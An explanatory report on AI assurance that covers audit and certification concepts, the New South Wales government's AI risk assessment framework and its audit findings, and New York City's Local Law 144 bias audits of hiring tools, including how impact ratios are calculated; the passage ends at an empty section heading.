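# AI assurance frameworks: what they require of developers, the audits and checks they specify, and how far they are carried out

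## What AI assurance is and what kinds of checks it uses

AI assurance is the work of checking an AI system, or the organisation that builds it, against stated requirements and reporting the result to people who must decide whether to rely on it. These people may include a hospital buying diagnostic software, an insurer, a regulator, or a job applicant whose CV a program will sort. Few of them can inspect the system themselves, and the developer, who can, has a commercial interest in the result. The term comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. Assessors gather data on how a system functions and documents on its design, compare these with a benchmark such as a technical standard or a regulation, and communicate their findings in a report or certificate. An assurance framework is a document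 or law that sets out who must check what, when, and with what evidence.

Assurance depends on the benchmark a system is checked against. Without standards, the UK government warned, "we have advice, not assurance". The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the accounting profession's international rules for assurance on anything other than past financial figures, requires criteria to be relevant, complete, neutral and understandable. Different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances must also reach reasonably consistent results. A vague expectation such as "The system shall be fair" does not qualify until somebody specifies which groups to compare, what measure to use and how large a gap is too large. In AI, that step is often missing or disputed. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the US advocacy group the Center for Democracy and Technology, notes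 that it remains notoriously difficult to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

Suppose a bank is building a model to score applicants for personal loans. An engineer who runs the model on 10,000 past loans and counts its correct predictions has evaluated it, which means measuring its performance without judging whether it passes. An auditor starts with a fixed requirement, such as the bank's own rule that a second team must reproduce a model's error rate before the model goes live. The auditor then collects records, interviews staff and states whether the bank met the rule. Assurance includes both kinds of work, and others, as long as the result reaches someone who relies on it.

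ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, set out the standard vocabulary for such checks in *Conformity assessment* (2020). They define testing as determining a characteristic of something according to a procedure. They define an audit as obtaining information about something and evaluating that information objectively to find how far it meets requirements specified beforehand.

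Writers on AI define assurance terms differently. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification (confirming that a specific claim is true) from evaluation (measuring or characterising a system or the organisation behind it). They call any activity that involves either an assessment, and treat an audit as an especially systematic assessment. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), who built and tried out a prototype of outside assurance, contrast auditing with assurance. They say auditors look at outcomes, mostly after deployment, and in a punitive spirit, while assurance professionals look at both outcomes and processes throughout a system's life and try to help. They acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for much of what they call assurance.

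Their distinction is hard to reconcile with usage in the older fields. ISO/IEC list management systems and processes as things that can be audited, and accountants treat an audit of a company's accounts as one type of assurance engagement. The broad sense of "audit", an examination of evidence against fixed criteria that ends in a stated finding, is also safer to assume when reading laws. A statute that orders an audit may mean one statistical calculation or an examination of the whole company, and only its detailed provisions show which it means.

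### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

ISO/IEC sort checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. In a first-party check, the developer examines its own work. A consultant whom the developer hires and controls still counts as first-party, so paying an outsider to run an internal audit does not make it independent. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer. Regulators and consumer groups are also second parties because they represent users, though many readers would expect them to count as independent. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Kim and colleagues use "third party" more loosely, for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department.

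The IAASB requires at least three parties: a responsible party (here the bank), a practitioner who does the checking, and intended users of the report. The practitioner cannot be either of the others, and the bank cannot be the only intended user, but the bank may well hire and pay the practitioner. An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to please the client. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and they call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

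A declaration is a developer's own statement that it meets the requirements, while certification is a third party's statement that the developer meets them. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier or tester is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. For example, the bank might want a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI.

1. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone, so the bank hires a certification body, whose auditors examine the bank.
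2. An accreditation body assesses the certification body, partly by watching its auditors at work.
3. The state recognises the accreditation body. In Britain the government has appointed the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) as the only national one. Elsewhere an accreditor's authority may rest on contracts or on acceptance in the market.

This chain of accreditation and certification is new for AI. In September 2025, seven certification bodies were near the end of UKAS's first round of assessments for ISO/IEC 42001, and twelve more assessments were under way. A certifier can sell certificates without accreditation, but then no accreditor has examined the certifier. Even a certificate from an accredited certifier has limits, because a statement of conformity does not in itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, according to ISO/IEC.

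### What assessors can examine

An assessor can review the developer's documents, examine how the developer built the system or how it manages its own organization, test the system, or study how the system affects people once it is in use.

| What the assessor examines | Usual check | What the check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and documents | Risk assessment, impact assessment | Writing down, usually before launch, what could go wrong and whom the system could harm |
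| The development process | Compliance audit | Comparing records of the work with internal policy, regulation or law |
| The organisation's management | Management-system audit, often for a certificate | Finding out who is responsible for what, and whether staff follow the procedures |
| The system's behaviour | Performance test, bias audit, red-teaming | Measuring accuracy, comparing results between groups of people, attacking the system on purpose |
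| Effects in use | Monitoring, impact evaluation | Tracking errors, complaints and outcomes after release |

Some checks combine methods from several rows of the table. In product regulation, a conformity assessment usually means the procedure a developer follows to show, before sale, that a product meets the requirements. It can combine tests, document review and a management audit. ISO/IEC use the term more broadly, to cover nearly everything in the table. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

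Risk and impact assessments overlap in practice. A risk assessment may include dangers to the company itself, such as damage to its reputation, while an impact assessment concerns wider effects on equality, human rights, data protection or the environment. In a hypothetical bias audit described by the UK government, an auditor tests a program that sifts job candidates and finds that it favours people from a certain area. The program is not given candidates' ethnicity, but their home addresses can indicate it.

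British business leaders know some of these checks much better than others. The research for *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a report by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), included a survey of 1,347 of them. Familiarity was 98% for risk assessments and 94% for performance tests and compliance audits, but 62% for bias audits, 61% for conformity assessments and 35% for red-teaming. Businesses were using the best-known checks long before they had any AI. People can know a term without using the technique, so these figures are at best an upper limit on use.

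### Reasonable and limited assurance

Two auditors can examine the same bank against the same law and give readers very different grounds for confidence. Accountants therefore define two levels of assurance. Both depend on what the IAASB calls engagement risk, the chance that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion when the information under examination is materially wrong.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of missing something to an acceptably low level. For a bank's lending model, this might mean working out where errors are most likely, rerunning the model on a sample of real applications and tracing individual refusals through the files. The conclusion takes a positive form: "In our opinion, the bank has complied, in all material respects, with the lending law." For limited assurance, the practitioner does less, perhaps interviewing managers and scanning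 summary figures for oddities, and accepts a higher risk of missing something. The conclusion takes a negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the bank has not complied." The negative form leaves open that the practitioner would have found a breach by looking harder, a difference that a hurried reader could miss.

The threshold for an error that matters is the same in both cases because it depends on what users need to know, not on how much checking the practitioner does. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. If the bank withholds evidence the practitioner needs, the practitioner cannot give a clean conclusion at either level of assurance.

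It is less clear how well this carries over to AI. Accountants may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. Brundage and colleagues think this is too trusting for the most capable AI systems and propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much the auditor accepts on the company's word. They place the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

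The other difficulty is that findings can go out of date. Under the IAASB rules, a conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined. That matters little for last year's accounts, but a developer can alter an AI system every week, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding may become misleading within days.

### One loan-scoring system, from idea to retirement

DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* sets out which checks suit which stage of a system's life. The hypothetical bank can choose its checks by stage in the same way.

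The process starts with a proposal to replace the loan officers' first reading of each application with a score. Before anyone collects data, the bank carries out risk and impact assessments to work out who might lose access to credit, what happens to applicants with almost no credit history, and whether the score is likely to do better than the officers do now. The evidence at this point is mostly a written statement of purpose, a description of how officers decide today, and interviews with the officers and, if the bank is thorough, with people it has turned down.

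Next the bank assembles ten years of loan records. A data protection assessment covers the risks to the people in them, and a compliance auditor will want to see where the records came from, who cleaned them and which ones dropped out. The records show repayment outcomes only for people the bank lent to, not for applicants it refused. DSIT schedules bias audits from the development stage onwards, although its definition of a bias audit includes bias in the input data. A bank that waits until development may discover the gap after it has built a model on the data.

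Once the model is built, testers run it on loans that were not used in training and compare its error rate with a limit the bank set in advance. A bias auditor compares results between groups. If the model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the approval rates are 60% and 45%, and the auditor needs a criterion for deciding whether that gap is acceptable and what could justify it. The bank might also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that the software has some property, such as that a higher income never lowers a score if everything else stays the same. These checks require the model, the test data, the code and a log of the versions the developers discarded.

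Before launch, a conformity assessor compares the whole file with the requirements if the law or a contract calls for an assessment. A management auditor needs time with the staff to ask which employees can override a score and who has the power to switch the system off. The auditor then looks for signs that they have ever done so in a trial. A red team needs a running copy of the system so it can submit forged payslips and reworded job titles and see what changes the score.

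After launch, the evidence comes from real applicants' defaults, complaints and appeals, and from changes in who applies. The bank repeats the bias audit on live decisions. After a year, it can carry out an impact evaluation, which compares the system's actual effects with those the first impact assessment predicted. If the bank retrains the model in the meantime, the earlier test results cover only the old version.

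DSIT keeps compliance audits and impact evaluation in place when a system is retired. The bank would still need these checks because borrowers are still repaying loans priced using the old scores, and a refused applicant may complain months later. An auditor would look for records that the personal data was deleted and for an archived copy of the model, because nobody can reconstruct a disputed refusal without that copy.

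### What to ask of a framework

Because frameworks attach the same few words to very different amounts of work, anyone judging one has six questions to ask.

- Who checks? The answer should cover who chooses and pays the assessor, and whether anyone has accredited that assessor.
- Against what? A numerical limit, a list of procedures and a company's own promises are all possible criteria, and a developer that writes its own can write easy ones.
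- With what access? The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a range from relevant documents alone to the inner workings of the system. Assessors often struggle to get what they need, in part because developers fear for their commercial secrets.
- What happens on failure? A certifier can suspend or withdraw a certificate, and a regulator may be able to fine a company or block a release. Under some frameworks nothing follows at all.
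- What does the public see? Brundage and colleagues suggest a summary or redacted report for outsiders and the full text for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.
- How often does anyone do it? A framework may prescribe a demanding check that few developers ever undergo.

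## New South Wales: risk assessment of AI projects in government

Since March 2022, the Australian state of New South Wales has required its government agencies to assess the risks of the AI systems they use. The duty falls on the agency using the system, even if a company built it. Agencies mostly assess their own systems, and a committee of experts advises on the riskiest cases. The scheme was the first compulsory one of its kind in Australia, according to the iTnews article *WA agencies made to check AI and automated decision tools' risks*.

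Weeks before the state announced the scheme, its Ombudsman had reported on failures in automated debt recovery at Revenue NSW, the agency that collects the state's taxes and fines. The agency can recover an unpaid fine by sending the debtor's bank a garnishee order, which instructs the bank to pay the debt from the debtor's account. Staff originally issued these orders by hand, according to the Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW*. Between 2016 and 2019 the agency unlawfully used an automated system without human oversight, which in some cases emptied the accounts of vulnerable people, according to iTnews' *NSW gov AI projects to face new risk regime*.

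### The 2022 questionnaire

The NSW Government's *Artificial intelligence assurance framework* required project teams to assess custom AI systems, customisable ones and anything they built on a generic AI platform. The only exemption was for widely available commercial products, such as satnavs or smoke detectors, that teams used as intended and did not customise. Read literally, the exemption also covered off-the-shelf chatbots, which public servants can use for many purposes without customising them.

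Teams answered 25 questions. The first 24 followed the state's five ethics principles (community benefit, fairness, privacy and security, transparency, and accountability), and the last was about procurement. Each possible answer came with an instruction.

| Question | Answer | What the team had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Did you consider systems without AI? | No | Stop, and talk to the owner of the policy or service |
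| Could the system cause significant or irreversible harm? | Yes | Stop unless clear legal advice allows the project, then seek an ethics committee's approval |
| Does the data reflect the people the project will affect? | No or unclear | Pause and deal with the gaps |
| Can people appeal easily and cheaply? | No | Pause and set up an appeals process |
| Can the system explain what led to a decision? | No, but a person decides | Set up a way to reverse decisions, and watch for harm during the pilot |

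Several questions offered a less demanding answer, that the system was "better than existing systems". A team whose data did not reflect the population could choose this answer and proceed to a pilot after consulting stakeholders, though it might also need advice from an ethics committee.

Teams also rated the risk of many possible problems, such as a misapplied fine or staff relying too heavily on the system, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. The guidance put most weight on how an agency would use the system. A sign that shows when the next bus is due was a low risk, while a system that reviewed people's eligibility for benefits without human input was a very high one. If a team could not answer a question, it had to rate the risk as midrange. The ratings that mattered most were for residual risk, which the team thought would remain after its planned safeguards, so the team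 also had to judge how well its own safeguards would work.

Four Responsible Officers had to complete the assessment or confirm its result. One was responsible for how staff used the system's output, one for the project's outcomes, one for technical performance and one for data governance, and the same person could not hold these roles. Splitting them made it harder for one enthusiast to approve a project without proper scrutiny, but the agency was still assessing its own project.

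A project went on to outside review if it cost more than A$5 million, received money from the state's Digital Restart Fund, or had a residual risk of midrange or higher. The agency could reject the reviewers' advice as long as it recorded its reasons. In the foreword, the minister praised an existing AI Review Committee, but the instructions for teams still listed the reviewer as an "AI review body (TBC)".

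Brookes reports in *NSW govt to refresh AI framework* that the committee passed about a dozen projects in its first year, all of which needed changes to pass. One was a facial matching system that Service NSW, the state's customer service agency, used to speed up background checks on people who work with children. The required changes are the best evidence that the committee makes a difference, although a dozen projects is a small number for a whole state government. Ian Oppermann, the committee's first chair, told InnovationAus, a technology policy news site, that the issue with advisory committees is "who is listening."

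### The 2024 and 2026 versions

In 2024 the state renamed the scheme the AI Assessment Framework and built it into the Digital Assurance Framework, its existing system for overseeing large technology projects. The NSW Government announced that the committee would consider AI projects that cost more than A$5 million and that assessors had rated as higher risk, whereas cost alone had previously been enough. Bateman (2025) explained in *NSW Digital Journey* that smaller projects and systems already in service could still reach the committee, but only if their residual risk was high or very high. Midrange risks no longer triggered a review, as they had in 2022.

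Other changes made the scheme stricter. Officials told Digital NSW, the state's digital agency, that they now treated any system using generative AI as higher risk. In *The NSW AI Assessment Framework* (2024), the NSW Government also added seven screening questions, such as whether the system influences a government decision with legal effect. A team that answered yes to any question, or was unsure, had to assume the risk was potentially elevated.

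The state replaced the questionnaire in January 2026. In *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework*, the NSW Government called the old self-assessments "lengthy, subjective" and promised to cut the time they took from days to less than 30 minutes. Daniel Ward, of the state's Office for AI, told Digital NSW that the old version took more than 40 hours and needed a lot of expert input, even for low-risk tools. He said the new initial assessment has 16 questions and takes 15 minutes. These figures all come from the people who run the scheme, and they cover only the questionnaire. Any privacy or legal review that follows from it will take longer.

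The old assessment was subjective because agencies set their own risk level. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped redesign it. CSIRO's *Building trust in government AI* reports that such assessments often depend on expert interpretation and sometimes give different results for similar uses. Agencies in New South Wales also brought in experts too early or too often, and ran privacy, cyber security and procurement reviews separately, which duplicated work.

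Teams now describe the system, and built-in scoring sets the level. The scoring separates two kinds of risk. Intrinsic risk comes from the task: its purpose, the people it affects, and whether anyone could undo the harm. It would be there even if a clerk did the job on paper. Design risk comes from choices about the system, such as how much it does without a person, how sensitive its data is, and whether people can get mistakes corrected. The scoring has four layers:

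1. Fixed rules treat some tasks as high risk by default, for example those that involve health, safety or fundamental rights.
2. Pattern matching finds dangerous combinations, such as sensitive data with no way to correct mistakes.
3. A safety net catches high risks that the first two layers may have missed.
4. A cumulative score classifies the system. If it disagrees with the earlier layers, the case may be a borderline one.

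This also changes which projects reach the committee. Under the 2024 rules, a team could identify a serious risk, list some safeguards, decide that the remaining risk was moderate and avoid a referral. The new questionnaire sets the risk level before counting any safeguards added later, though it does count features of the design itself, such as a route for appeals. Agencies must refer every system rated high or critical, regardless of cost.

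CSIRO tested the scoring on more than 2,400 uses of AI, including 20 reference cases with known risk levels. The reference cases came from real state projects, records of past AI incidents and examples in the EU AI Act, one of the laws the state aligned the new version with. CSIRO reports that the scoring consistently identified the high-risk cases. This is good evidence that accurate answers lead to a sensible rating, but we learn little from it about whether a busy project team will answer accurately.

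The rules changed again in July 2026, when the state issued an AI Operational Policy. According to *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* (Gliddon, 2026), agencies must now register every use of AI on a central platform, and they need a full assessment only if the registration process requires one. The policy excludes automation that follows predefined logic and makes no predictions or recommendations.

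A debt-recovery system that uses fixed rules might escape assessment because it is too simple to count as AI, even though it can empty a bank account just as a machine-learning system can.

### A tool that ranks benefit applications

Suppose a state agency that makes hardship payments receives more applications than its staff can read promptly, and wants a model to rank them so that caseworkers see the most urgent first. The steps below follow Digital NSW's *NSW Artificial Intelligence Assessment Framework* (2024), a page that Digital NSW has since updated for the framework's new version. The registration step from July 2026 is added at the start.

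1. **Registration.** The agency enters the tool on the platform. The tool makes recommendations about people's applications, so it would almost certainly need an assessment.
2. **Setting up.** The team confirms that it has the right expertise and records what the tool does, who is responsible for it and the date.
3. **The 16 questions.** The team reports that the model uses data on health and income and influences decisions about people in difficulty. The workbook returns a risk level and a list of compulsory checks, which might include a privacy impact assessment, a human rights impact assessment and a cyber security review. The state's own example of a high-risk system is a chatbot that helps people apply for services, so a tool that ranks the applications would probably get at least the same rating.
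4. **The deep dive.** The workbook offers further questions from a bank of 349. These might lead the team to notice that the model ranks applicants with poor English too low. Any new risk goes into a risk register. This step is optional, though the state recommends it.
5. **Sign-off and referral.** The team records the sign-off, files the workbook, enters the tool in the agency's AI register and sends the completed assessment to the committee's secretariat.
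6. **Committee review.** The committee advises on how to reduce the risks. The agency then decides whether to go ahead.
7. **Repeat assessments.** The agency runs the assessment again if the tool's features, data, purpose or decision context changes.

Edward Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, chairs the committee. Most members come from universities, companies and non-profits, but the head of Digital NSW and an assistant police commissioner are also members, according to Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee*. The committee is therefore independent of most agencies whose projects it reviews, but not fully independent of the state government.

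The company that built the ranking model has no direct duties under the scheme. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin predicted in 2022 that the requirements would reach suppliers through tenders, in which agencies would ask for evidence on security, privacy and bias. That depends on agencies writing these demands into their contracts.

### What the auditors found

The Audit Office of NSW, which examines state agencies and reports to Parliament, has reviewed their use of AI several times. Its 2025 report on internal controls counted 357 AI tools, some of them still pilots, in 21 of the 26 largest agencies. Fewer than half of the 21 had a formal AI policy or covered AI in their existing rules, and 15 kept an inventory, as iTnews reported in *NSW auditor*. The auditors wanted each agency to have its own policy because the statewide ethics principles do not cover practical matters such as who approves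 a new use or where staff report a problem.

The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) checked 15 AI projects at ten agencies that used AI heavily or had much to gain from it. Thirteen had been assessed under the state's framework, and the other two started before it existed. Four of the 15 had no cyber risk assessment.

Thirteen out of 15 is a good result, but the auditors chose agencies where AI matters most, so the rate may not hold across the government. All ten agencies keep a register of AI, but four list only the AI they have assessed under the framework, so a tool that skipped the assessment would not appear. Only half the agencies had an AI policy, and only one had considered the particular risks of AI in its procurement, through which the scheme is supposed to reach suppliers. The Audit Office told agencies to assess, by 30 June 2027, all the AI systems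 that require it.

In October 2025, the Audit Office of NSW's *Revenue NSW's administration of hardship assistance* found that Revenue NSW, the agency behind the unlawful garnishee orders, had not revisited its risk assessment for the garnishee system since 2023, according to Cyber Daily's *Audit on Revenue NSW found gaps in agency's AI risk mitigation* (2025). The agency also had not reassessed its AI tools against the state's framework, though the rules did not require it to. The auditors gave it until October 2026 to produce a current risk assessment for every automation and AI tool, according to iTnews's *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*.

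One of those tools estimates whether a debtor is vulnerable, and staff can use the result to spare that person a garnishee order. Its overall accuracy was 83% in April 2025, down from a reported 97% in July 2021. Revenue NSW had set no target against which to judge whether 83% was acceptable. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how well the tool identifies vulnerable people. If one debtor in twenty were vulnerable, a model that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate. The tool should instead be judged by how many vulnerable people it misses. The list of changes that trigger a new assessment also omits a fall in accuracy, though a model can become less accurate simply because the people it scores have changed.

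Almost all of this evidence concerns whether assessments were done properly. The audits found that some were missing, old or incomplete, and the Audit Office concluded that such gaps reduce confidence in the tools, but the audits do not establish that an unassessed tool hurt anyone. The closest evidence of harm they offer is the drop in the vulnerability model's accuracy. Each vulnerable person the model misses could face enforcement, but the published figures do not show how many did. The clearest evidence of harm is still the Ombudsman's, which concerns orders issued before the framework existed. It shows why a state might want such checks, but not whether the framework's checks work.

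There is just as little evidence of benefit. The Audit Office's model case is a camera system that detects drivers without seatbelts, one of the first projects the committee reviewed under the framework. The AI only filters the photographs, and at least three people look at each suspected offence before a fine is issued. Researchers at Monash University estimated that the programme would prevent 17 to 26 deaths over five years. Their estimate is a forecast about seatbelt enforcement, and it would be hard to say how much of any improvement was due to the risk assessment.

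### From state scheme to national framework

Other Australian governments copied the scheme before anyone had measured its effects. In February 2024, ministers from every jurisdiction except Tasmania and the Northern Territory agreed to establish a national framework for the assurance of AI in government, with common processes based on Australia's AI Ethics Principles. They approved the framework later that year, and the NSW Government said its own safeguards had formed the foundation.

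The Australian Capital Territory Government's *AI Assurance Self Assessment Template Draft* repeats some of the 2022 NSW form almost word for word. Unlike the NSW form, it covers generative AI even in unmodified commercial products. The Western Australian Government has agencies send their self-assessments to a central office, which enters them in a statewide register.

The federal government has adopted a similar model. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) introduced an AI impact assessment tool for federal agencies, with duties that take effect between June and December 2026. In June the DTA (2026) announced a federal AI Review Committee, which will give non-binding advice on new uses with a high residual risk. Federal agencies will thus judge their own safeguards before a referral, much as agencies in New South Wales did until January. New South Wales, in turn, aligned its 2026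 questionnaire with the national framework, and in July it replaced its own ethics policy with the national principles.

### Faster forms and honest answers

There is a good case for the shorter questionnaire. Assessing the 357 tools in the 2025 count would take about 90 hours at 15 minutes each, but more than 14,000 hours, or about eight years of one person's full-time work, at 40 hours each. An agency that must spend a week on forms for a program that summarises meetings has a strong incentive not to report it, and experts who assess such programs have less time for those that rank hardship claims.

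Apolitical, a network for public servants, argues that the new version also prevents agencies from setting their own requirements, because the level and the compulsory checks follow from the answers. That holds only once the agency has supplied the answers. The ranking tool's team, for example, could say that caseworkers decide every application and that the model only sets the reading order. That sounds accurate, and it might lower the rating enough to avoid the committee. But if the money runs out before caseworkers reach the end of the list, the remaining applicants are in effect refused because of their ranking. The scoring cannot detect this mistake, and every team that makes it will get the same wrong rating.

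More of the new questions have answers that can be checked, which is an advantage over the old ratings. An auditor would struggle to prove a "midrange" rating wrong, but can find out whether a model uses health data or whether a person reviews its output. This helps only if someone checks. Departments already report on their compliance in plans that Digital NSW collates, according to its *AI Assessment Framework Guidance* (2024), but these plans track whether agencies are applying the framework rather than whether their answers are accurate. The new platform would make it easy to draw a random sample of low-risk ratings and compare the answers with the systems themselves. The Audit Office's 2026–2029 work plan also includes a performance audit of agencies' use of AI, which could make the same comparison.

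## New York City: yearly bias audits of hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers from screening job applicants with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for race and sex bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tools in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since July 2023. It was the first law to set up third-party audits of AI systems, according to *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024).

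An employer in New York must have an outside auditor check its hiring tool for bias and produce numerical results, whereas agencies in New South Wales could for a long time rate their own tools as low risk. But the employer still decides whether the law applies to its tool, and many of the law's problems stem from that decision.

### Which tools count

The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that give a "simplified output", such as a score, a ranking or a recommendation. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. DCWP's final rule of 2023 defines both conditions narrowly. A computer must have picked at least some of the tool's inputs or their weights. Groves and colleagues point out that a formula with weights set by a manager therefore falls outside the law, even if the manager chose them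 in order to discriminate. The law also applies only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose a retailer with an office in Manhattan judges applicants on an interview, a skills test and a CV score generated by software. The law applies if the CV score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if all three count equally. Two employers using the same tool can therefore have different duties because they weight its score differently.

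Groves and colleagues read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rule and found evidence that vendors had lobbied to narrow this definition. Civil society groups wanted the "substantially assist" test removed because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, but it stayed in.

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's guidance for employers, explains that the law covers screening at any stage, not just the final decision. The law does not cover software that searches for people who have not yet applied. It applies only if the job is at a New York office at least part of the time, or is a remote job attached to one.

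### What the employer must do

If the law covers the retailer's tool, the retailer has to take these steps:

1. **Get an audit.** The auditor cannot have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and cannot work for the retailer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.
2. **Publish a summary.** The careers section of the retailer's website must show the date of the audit, where the data came from, the results for each group, how many people the auditor could not place in a group, and when the retailer started using the tool. The summary has to stay up for six months after the last use.
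3. **Give notice.** Applicants who live in the city must learn at least ten business days beforehand that the retailer will use the tool, and which qualifications or characteristics it assesses. A general notice on the careers page is enough. It must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the retailer does not have to offer one.
4. **Do it again.** After a year the audit expires, and the retailer must get a new one or stop using the tool.

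The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use and each failure to give notice is a separate violation. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that it was unclear whether the fine applied per candidate, which would make the total far higher.

An employer whose audit shows a large gap between groups can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but DCWP refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

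### How the duty reaches developers

Most employers that use such tools rent them, and the vendor that built the tool has no duties under the law. DCWP states that the vendor "is not responsible for a bias audit of the tool." But a New York customer cannot lawfully use a covered tool without an audit, so the vendor has a commercial reason to help.

The vendor can commission the audit, and the rule allows the auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling spares small firms the cost of separate audits, but a first-time user's published audit contains no data on that firm's own applicants.

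Audits can be harder when vendors are reluctant to share data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024, and access to data was one of the main complaints. The employer has the legal duty, but the vendor often has the data. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems or sensitive records, and their non-disclosure agreements with employers also hindered access. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor" to get the data for a proper audit. Another had clients who released little data until the first results suggested a problem.

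In the same interviews, several auditors credited the law with giving clients a reason to adopt wider safeguards for AI, and one said it had got clients to document their systems. These accounts come from people who sell audit services, and the changes they describe would not appear in any published table.

The auditors also disagreed about what an auditor's role is. Some only did the calculations, some advised clients on how to reduce bias, and some prepared clients for an audit by someone else. Many had existing relationships with the companies they audited. Some early audits were done by another department of the employer, on the theory that this counted as independent, though the final rule excludes anyone who works for the company using the tool.

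### Rates and ratios

The arithmetic is simple, and the rule spells it out. For a tool that selects people or sorts them into classes, the auditor works out a selection rate for each group:

selection rate = people in the group who advance ÷ people in the group who applied

Many tools give scores instead. For those the auditor finds the median score of all applicants, the score with half the sample on either side, and calculates a scoring rate:

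scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median ÷ people in the group

Either rate then goes into the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate

If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the rates are 50% and 42%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84. The auditor repeats this for each race or ethnicity category and for each combination of sex with race or ethnicity. The required audit does not cover age or disability.

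Readers usually compare the ratio with 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, US federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", so the ratio alone does not prove that a tool is fair or unlawful. Local Law 144 does not use the threshold, but most of the auditors Groves and colleagues interviewed felt obliged to address it because their clients cared about it.

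The ratio also doesn't reflect the number of people it is based on. With 100 applicants of each sex, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 50 selected against 42 about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 of each, the same ratio of 0.84 would be very hard to attribute to chance. In small groups, one person can change the ratio substantially. In one of the City of New York's worked examples, 7 of 17 Native American women advance, for a ratio of 0.79. If one more had advanced, the ratio would have been 0.90.

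The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. They must still publish that category's rate and number of applicants, so readers can calculate the missing ratio.

The scoring rate has a different weakness, because it is based on the median score and few employers interview everyone in the top half. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the scoring rates are equal and the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, 15 men and 5 women, the interview rates are 15% and 5%, a ratio of 0.33. An audit based on the median would miss this gap. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities across the whole range of scores, in a way that reflects how employers use them.

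### Applicants of unknown sex or race

Many applicants do not state their sex or race. The auditor reports how many there are and leaves them out of the calculation, which can change the answer a lot. Add to the earlier example 40 rejected applicants whose sex nobody recorded:

| Who the 40 were | Men's rate | Women's rate | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a city audit | 50/100 = 50% | 42/100 = 42% | 0.84 |
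| All women | 50/100 = 50% | 42/140 = 30% | 0.60 |
| 20 women and 20 men | 50/120 = 42% | 42/120 = 35% | 0.84 |
| All men | 50/140 = 36% | 42/100 = 42% | 0.85, with men now behind |

Gerchick and colleagues applied similar reasoning to every real audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. (A report can cover several tools or jobs.) In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

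For each group, the researchers assumed that all the applicants whose group was unknown belonged to it. They calculated the group's rate once as if the tool had rejected all these applicants and once as if it had advanced them all, with the other groups' rates held fixed. Most of the reported ratios were above 0.8, but 70% of them could have been below it.

The researchers acknowledge that the 70% is a worst case, since the unknown applicants will rarely all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. They suggest that auditors also publish the selection rate of the unknown applicants. This would narrow the range, and auditors could do it without asking anyone about race.

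DCWP bars filling gaps in demographic data with inferred data, such as a guess at someone's race from their name. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that this happens anyway. One client with no data on gender had assumed an even split, because the US population is about half male and half female.

### Null compliance

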